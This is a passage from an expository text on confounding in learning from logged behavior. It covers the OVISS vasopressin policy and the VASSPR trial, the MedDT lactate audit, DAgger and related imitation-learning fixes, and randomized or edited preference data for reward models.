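Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their policy with three simple rules, which started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after shock began. Following any of these rules was associated with higher mortality than the doctors' usual care. Murray and colleagues consider these comparisons clinically irrelevant because current guidelines and evidence favor starting sooner. They suggest starting at a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or six hours of shock. If one of these earlier rules had done as well as the learned policy, the benefit could have come from starting early, without a model that weighs 14 features.

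Murray and colleagues also doubt that the state contains enough information. Suppose two patients have a lactate of 3, but one has come down from 6 and the other has risen from 1.5. A doctor would see that the first is recovering and the second is getting worse, but a policy that receives only current values may treat them alike. They recommend adding recent trends and earlier treatments to the state, although a policy that sees earlier treatments may learn simply to repeat them, which is the copycat problem.

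The reward function is another weak point, because small rewards for surviving and improving can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. In an example from The Bottom Line, one patient leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and another dies after 44. Both score 24 points if we count only the rewards for survival and the penalty for death, and ignore the discount.

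These choices affected the study's results. When the researchers changed γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was no longer statistically significant when they either gave every component of the reward equal weight or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Nobody has a medical reason to prefer a γ of 0.99 to one of 0.95, though these results don't show that the original settings were wrong.

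Murray and colleagues compare OVISS with pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). They consider the OVISS result better than expected from those trials. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the trials' interval. The trials also mostly tested whether to give these drugs, while OVISS examined when to start vasopressin.

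Other observational studies of the question have had mixed results. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* (White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues, 2025) emulated a target trial and found a benefit from starting vasopressin within six hours. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) emulated a different trial, using two of the databases that OVISS had used for validation. It compared patients who got vasopressin within three hours with patients who stayed on norepinephrine alone. In the larger database, vasopressin had no clear effect on mortality (+1.6 percentage points, −7.8 to +5.5). Zhang and colleagues consider this comparison especially prone to confounding by indication, because the vasopressin group was on more than twice as much norepinephrine at the start.

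### A randomized trial of early and late vasopressin

An earlier randomized trial, VASST, had given some reason to expect a benefit from starting vasopressin early. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin did not improve survival among the trial's 778 patients overall. Among those with less severe shock, however, 26.5% of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the group on norepinephrine alone. Subgroup results like this are often due to chance, so testing whether an early start helps required a separate trial.

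*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial that ran at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between two recommended strategies, with the first chosen at random. One was to add vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 of norepinephrine, and the other was to wait until 0.4. Doctors could depart from the recommendation if they thought a patient needed something else, but the trial still counted every adult treated for septic shock under the strategy in force when that patient entered.

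The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that survival over 28 days did not differ significantly between the two strategies among the 3,959 patients, and that time spent out of hospital was similar. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy.

The two thresholds are a good test of the general lesson many readers took from OVISS. The policy's median starting dose was 0.20 and the doctors' was 0.37, so the trial's early strategy began at a lower dose than the policy typically did, and the late strategy was close to ordinary practice. If starting vasopressin sooner saved many lives, fewer patients should have died under the early strategy than under the late one.

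The trial might still have missed a benefit as large as the one OVISS suggested. Peltan and colleagues expected 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the trial could probably detect a drop of about 4 percentage points. They expected about 70% of patients to need a dose of at least 0.1, and 40% of those patients to die under the late strategy. If the early strategy multiplied those patients' odds of death by 0.81, as OVISS suggested, deaths among all patients would fall by about 3.5 points. The trial was therefore more likely than not to detect such an effect, but far from certain to. Its chance was lower if doctors often ignored the recommendations.

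VASSPR also did not test the learned policy. The policy recommended starting below a dose of 0.08 in a quarter of cases and above 0.45 in another quarter, depending on the patient's condition. If it chose the right moment for each patient, using one threshold for everyone might lose the benefit. It is also possible that the best dose at which to start is about 0.2 and that 0.1 and 0.4 are equally far from ideal. The policy might therefore still work, but these explanations are less plausible than the simple claim that earlier is better, and the evidence for them still comes from the confounded records.

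### A model that treated sicker patients less

Ren and Liao audited two policies that set doses of both fluids and vasopressors. They trained both on MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, with 44 features recorded at four-hour intervals. The first, MedDT, is a Decision Transformer trained to reproduce the doctors' doses. Its inputs include the doses the patient has already received. The second, HCT-RL, doesn't take earlier doses as input. Its training combines imitation with reinforcement learning, gives more weight to unusual actions, and penalizes high value estimates for actions rare in the log.

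Ren and Liao first scored both models in the usual ways. Besides the error in predicting doses, they used fitted Q-evaluation, another form of off-policy evaluation. It resembles fitted Q-iteration, but it follows the policy under test instead of always choosing the action with the highest value:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

This avoids the enormous weights of importance sampling, but the result depends on the model's guesses about actions that the log rarely contains.

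They then set lactate in real patients' records to each of 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. High lactate is a sign of severe shock, and guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment.

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doses (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value (higher is better) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |

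MedDT had better scores than HCT-RL, although its estimated value was only about 3% higher. But the amount of treatment it recommended fell by about 15% as lactate rose, then partly recovered at the highest lactate levels. The amount HCT-RL recommended rose steadily with lactate, by about 10% in total.

Ren and Liao call MedDT's behavior toxic mimicry and attribute it to what they call the palliative confounder. When a patient is dying and the family and doctors agree to stop life-sustaining treatment, doctors reduce the vasopressors. Lactate is often very high at that point, so very high lactate is associated with falling doses in the log. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients with moderate lactate are moving to comfort care and get no vasopressor, while the other 95 get a dose of 0.4. Of every 100 patients with very high lactate, 40 are moving to comfort care and get none, while the other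 60 get 0.5. A clone trained without data on the goal of care learns that the average dose falls from 0.38 to 0.30 as lactate rises, even though doctors gave higher doses to the patients with very high lactate they were still trying to save.

### Was withdrawal of care the cause?

This explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao had no labels for the goal of care, so they couldn't check whether the records of dying patients produced the pattern. A direct test would be to remove those patients, retrain MedDT, and see whether its treatment still fell as lactate rose. This may be feasible, because Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with earlier do-not-resuscitate orders or plans for comfort care in a study using MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital. Such labels might miss some patients whose treatment doctors had decided to withdraw, but they would allow a first check.

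Other explanations are possible. The audit changed lactate but left the earlier doses alone, so MedDT's input described patients with extreme lactate whose doctors had not responded to it. In real records, that combination may mean that the doctors thought the lactate had another cause, such as a liver that clears it slowly. The doctors' restraint could then be valid evidence for MedDT to use that less treatment was needed. Some of the highest lactate levels must also be very rare alongside otherwise stable readings, and a model's output in such cases may reflect extrapolation. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their method assumes one biomarker can change independently of the others.

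The measure of treatment combines fluids and vasopressors into one number, so it can't show which of them MedDT reduced. If it reduced mainly the fluids, the result would fit less well with an explanation based on withdrawing vasopressors. The result also comes from the single training run with the lowest error, and Ren and Liao didn't repeat the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

The comparison with HCT-RL can't settle the cause either, because the two models differ in their inputs, training objectives and use of estimated values. One part of HCT-RL's training counts errors on nonzero doses 21 times as heavily as errors on zero doses, which could make it treat more aggressively regardless of what it had learned about dying patients. To find out whether earlier doses were responsible, Ren and Liao would need to train MedDT without them and change nothing else. HCT-RL's weights depend only on how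 common an action is in a given recorded state, so they can't distinguish a dose reduced for comfort care from one reduced because the patient was recovering.

Finally, the audit judges policies against treatment guidelines, so it would fail a policy that had discovered something better and wouldn't catch one that copied a mistake in the guidelines. Guidelines also change. Ren and Liao used the 2021 edition of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, and SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) has since updated it, with 46 statements on matters the earlier edition didn't address. Ren and Liao accept that passing the audit doesn't show that a policy would improve patients' outcomes, and they call the audit a safety screen to use before clinical testing.

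Most of these objections don't affect the finding about MedDT's behavior. Changing the input was an experiment on the model, so the higher lactate value did cause the lower treatment in that trained copy. A hospital would want an explanation before using the model, even if withdrawal of care turned out to be irrelevant.

### Which checks found which faults

The policies most easily passed the checks that depended most on the original log or on similar records. Testing OVISS at 227 more hospitals made it less likely that the policy had learned quirks of five hospitals in California. But if doctors everywhere consider the same unrecorded facts when they decide on vasopressin, every hospital's records will have the same confounding.

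| Check | Fault it revealed | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at other hospitals | None in OVISS | Whether all the hospitals shared the same confounding |
| Estimated value | None in OVISS or MedDT | Whether the log omitted something important |
| Negative controls | None in OVISS | Whether severity confounded the result, since the controls were unsuitable |
| E-value | A fairly weak hidden factor could explain the OVISS association | Whether such a factor exists |
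| Changing γ, the reward or the time step | The OVISS association depended on these choices | Which choices are right |
| Changing the model's input | MedDT gave less treatment as lactate rose | Why it did so |
| Randomized trial (VASSPR) | Starting vasopressin early brought no detectable benefit | Whether timing it patient by patient would help |

Two of the most informative checks, retraining with a different reward and changing lactate in a model's input, needed only computing time and no new patients. A developer could run both on any policy learned from a log before asking a hospital to try it.

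## Collecting new data by intervention

Drug researchers emulate trials because real ones are often slow, expensive or unethical. VASSPR needed 13 hospitals and nearly 4,000 patients to compare two thresholds for starting one drug. A developer who wonders whether users vote for padded answers can pad a random half of the answers and compare the votes. When an experiment is that easy to run, there is little reason to reconstruct it from a log using assumptions that can't be checked against the log.

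Observational methods can still help a developer decide which experiments to run first, and they remain useful when an experiment would be dangerous or impossible. A small experiment can also make a large log more useful. A company that sends harder queries to a larger model could send 1% of queries to a model picked at random. With a million queries a day, that gives 10,000 unconfounded queries for checking an estimate from the other 99%, much as drug researchers check trial emulations against actual trials.

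### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The standard way to collect new data for a clone is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a clone on the recording.
2. Let the clone do the task, and record the states it reaches.
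3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the states and answers to the earlier data, and train a new clone on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that does best in validation.

In the earlier traffic light example, a clone that repeats the last action gets 99 of the 100 frames right. When this clone controls the car, it stays stopped after the light changes, and the expert labels each of the 50 green-light frames "go". In the combined data, repeating the last action is right in 149 of 200 frames, while following the light is right in all 200.

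In the original log, the driver chose both the previous action and the next one, usually for the same reason, and the clone copied the resulting correlation. In the new data, the clone chooses the previous action and the expert supplies the next one, which breaks that correlation. The expert's labels therefore show what the expert would do after an action the expert did not choose, which is close to p(a | do(previous action)).

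Ross and colleagues were concerned with distribution shift rather than confounding. With enough rounds, DAgger's extra loss over T steps is roughly uTε, compared with up to T²ε for plain cloning. For DAgger, ε is the error rate on states that the clones reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This number is small for a car that drifts slightly out of its lane but can be as large as T for a car that drives off a cliff, in which case the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

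DAgger can also disappoint in practice. In Wen and colleagues' driving test, it did little better than plain cloning.

### When the expert still sees more

More labels wouldn't fix the clone in the invented clinic, because its only input would still be the alert, not the illness itself. Fresh labels would help after the clinic changed its sensor, because they would show that the alert no longer indicated illness.

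In longer tasks, the learner may be able to work out the hidden fact from what happens. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this using the game with five slot machines, in which only the expert knows which machine is good. After each play, the learner gets noisy feedback on whether the choice was right.

Suppose the expert plays the good machine 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 90% of the time. If a clone tries a wrong machine and gets negative feedback, the odds in favor of that machine should be divided by 9. But the clone also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. The odds therefore rise fourfold after negative feedback, and the clone plays the same machine again. If the feedback were right 99% of the time, negative feedback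 would divide the odds by 99, and the clone would switch machines.

Swamy and colleagues found that a slight change in the noise could turn a clone that matched the expert into one that repeated its first choice for 2,000 rounds and was right in only one game in five. A learner that treated its own choices as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a plain clone the last five states made it perform worse. DAgger had no such sharp decline and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

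They prove that methods like DAgger can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Mistakes made before the learner discovers that fact don't affect the long-run average. Their example of a task without recovery is a clone whose chance of falling off a cliff at step t is 1/(t + 1). Its error rate shrinks toward zero, but its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1%.

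Sometimes the history contains no information about what the expert reacted to. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver hears car horns but the log contains only video. If nothing on camera changes when a horn sounds, the clone can't learn when to react without a microphone, even if the expert labels every frame correctly.

### Choosing the starting state

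An engineer who can't query an expert on demand may still be able to choose how each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) used this control to find misleading features without the expert queries or rewards that de Haan and colleagues' search required.

The engineer sets the starting state at random, for example the car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian, and records what the expert does next. For each feature the clone could use, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and one of the expert's next few actions. If not, it hides the feature from the clone. The test uses the starting state because later in a drive almost everything is correlated through shared history. A brake light in the first frame is unrelated to the randomly chosen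 starting state, so the method would hide it.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and reaching for a target, with the expert's previous action drawn in a corner of the image. Their clone did much better than a plain one and nearly as well as one trained with that corner painted over by hand. A gap remained on the reaching task, probably because the image encoder hadn't separated the features cleanly. Under their assumptions and with enough data, the method never hides a feature that the expert uses. It deals only with recorded features, so it wouldn't help a clone that lacks the weather forecast.

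### Correcting a robot while it works

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues collect corrections while a robot is in use. A large pretrained model controls the robot, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. The large model stays fixed while a small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the model had planned, and adds this correction to the model's later actions.

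Giving the small network the large model's planned movement as input turned out to be harmful. Suppose the model plans to move 5 mm right and the operator moves 2 mm left, so the correction is −7 mm. The network can get −5 mm by flipping the sign of its input, but it has to learn the remaining −2 mm, which is the operator's whole action, from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that fitting the correction in this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which a small network can't do well from a few takeovers. They instead give the network only the size of the planned movement.

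In a simulated pad-placing task, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with the correction network. With a version of the network that also took the planned action as input, it succeeded only 40.0% of the time. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger that retrains the large model on human takeovers, reached 20.0% with two hours of data. Each real-robot figure comes from 30 attempts.

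Guo and colleagues seem to overstate the fault when they describe it as causal confusion that no amount of data removes. The large model plans its action from images that the small network also receives, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data could infer the plan from them. Hiding the plan probably helps because data and network size are limited, which is closer to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis than to a hidden confounder.

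They also list several forms of causal confusion, including cars that stay stopped, copycat policies and robots that ignore instructions, and write that each has needed its own fix or else costly expert queries. "None of these has been shown to transfer to another instance," they add. They make this claim in their review of earlier work and didn't test it, and it isn't clear whether they mean to include DAgger. The claim fits most of the remedies described so far. Gaze training, for example, isn't designed for copycat policies. DAgger comes closest to an exception, since the same procedure can address both the brake light and the repeated action, but it can't supply information that the policy never receives.

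### Randomizing what people judge

Developers who collect preferences can assign prompts to raters at random. In the medical chatbot example, clinicians would then judge half of the technical questions instead of 90%. The technical answer's share of the votes would fall from 83% to 55%, its value under do(technical question).

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. Their evidence for its benefit comes from relabeled data, where accuracy on mismatched cases rose as prompts became less tied to the judge's aim. One drawback of random assignment is that a layperson may be unable to judge an answer to a cardiologist's question. The 55% also averages two groups who want different things, so the developer still needs to record who is voting.

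*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 annotators in five countries judged answers to the researchers' prompts and then answers to their own. Comparing each person's votes on the two kinds of prompt could show how much the votes depend on whether that person wrote the prompt. But the annotators' own prompts always came second, so practice or tiredness could also explain a difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls for data on individual raters or controlled annotation experiments to tie a model's behavior to raters' tiredness. For example, a company could randomize when each prompt appears during a shift.

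Randomizing the order of the two responses is easier. Suppose people pick the left one 60% of the time when both are equally good. If a new model's answers always appear on the left, it seems to beat an equally good old model by 60% to 40%. Random order brings its share back to 50%. The bias still adds a little noise, so a response that should win 73% of votes wins about 72%. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test chatbots, had six annotators complete 72 tasks and randomized the order for half of the assignments. If the other half kept one order, the same preference for the left would still give one of two equal models 55% of the votes.

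Neither step helps if people vote for the wrong reasons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that developers often don't specify the criteria for judging, especially when the raters are experts, and that even experts may judge citations by lazy shortcuts. Randomization wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly randomized study would be measuring votes based on those shortcuts. The paper suggests giving raters clear rubrics, or tools that show them the cited passages.

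### Editing one feature at a time

A developer can also edit a response to change a single quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that does this with a language model. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model trains on both versions, with the better one labeled as the winner.

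Such edits rarely change only one thing, since adding a missing fact also makes an answer longer. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Because neither answer addresses that question, the reward model learns not to favor one for its length or style. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, for one mid-sized model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

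| | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

When Crome and the standard reward model each chose the best of 32 responses to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%, and the rest were ties. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the edits, but it doesn't depend on one particular editor. With a smaller open model as the editor, Crome averaged 85.2% and standard training 80.6%.

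The labels on these edited pairs come from the instructions given to the editing model, not from human votes, so the results show that a reward model can learn distinctions the developer has chosen. To find out whether length or flattery sways people, the developer would have to show edited pairs to raters.

Either use requires edits that change only the feature in question. *DynaCF* (2026) shortens winning answers to test for length bias, and by default it rejects any edit whose token overlap with the original is below 0.55. In structured tasks such as mathematics, the edit must also preserve every number. These checks catch severe damage, but an edit could delete a 20-word warning from a 200-word answer and still keep 90% of the words.

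### Learning to experiment from passive data

Developers may not need to run these experiments if a model can learn to run its own after seeing enough of other people's. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this with behavioral cloning in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023).

In their simplest task, five variables affect one another in a pattern that changes every episode. The expert sets each variable in turn, watches what happens, and then uses the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The clone trained only on records of the expert doing this. In the test, variable D was the strongest influence on variable E, though it had never affected E in training, even indirectly. The clone ran the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those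 of rules based on correlations.

The training data had to contain an expert's interventions and their results. In a harder task, where the agent had to discover which property of an object mattered, the data also included explanations, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature. Without these explanations, the clones learned and generalized less readily. A 70-billion-parameter language model could apply the strategy to a new property after four examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ordinary text has plenty of such material, including scientific papers and accounts of debugging.

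This is good evidence that passive training can teach more than correlations, but it is less helpful for learning from logged behavior. In the simplest task, the expert began each episode knowing no more about the links than the clone did, so its early choices didn't rely on knowledge the clone lacked. But the doctor in the clinic and the player who knows which slot machine is good act on facts the clone doesn't have. Most prescriptions are also not experiments, and their records rarely include the reason for the choice.

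The clone must also be free to intervene when it is in use, so a passively trained model still has to run experiments after deployment. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners and that active training will generally give more robust strategies.

### Where experiments stay hard

In medicine, how hard it is to intervene depends on the question. Testing whether a drug works requires giving it to people, but a hospital could study what influences doctors' prescribing without putting patients at risk. It could show doctors real records with one value changed and ask what they would prescribe. Their answers might differ from their decisions on the ward, where they can examine the patient.

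Driving emergencies are a problem for DAgger because the clone has to be in control when it makes its mistakes. Engineers can't let a real car speed toward a child to ask the expert for a label. They can stage this in a simulator, but the simulated road contains only the hazards and cues they thought to include. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) replaces expert queries with exploration by the learner, but this is no safer on a real icy road.

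Detecting rare harms requires very large experiments. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a proposed change might double that rate. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the doubling needs about 235,000 conversations in each group. A large company could collect these quickly, but if the change does double the rate, the experiment will cause about 24 extra cases of dangerous advice, whereas studying past conversations would cause none.

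A developer can't go back and run an experiment on the interactions in past user logs. The users may be impossible to contact, and the company may have retired the models that answered them. A developer can show the old prompts to new raters, but they don't have the original users' reasons for asking. Any correction depends on what the company recorded at the time, such as who was voting and how likely the system was to show each response.
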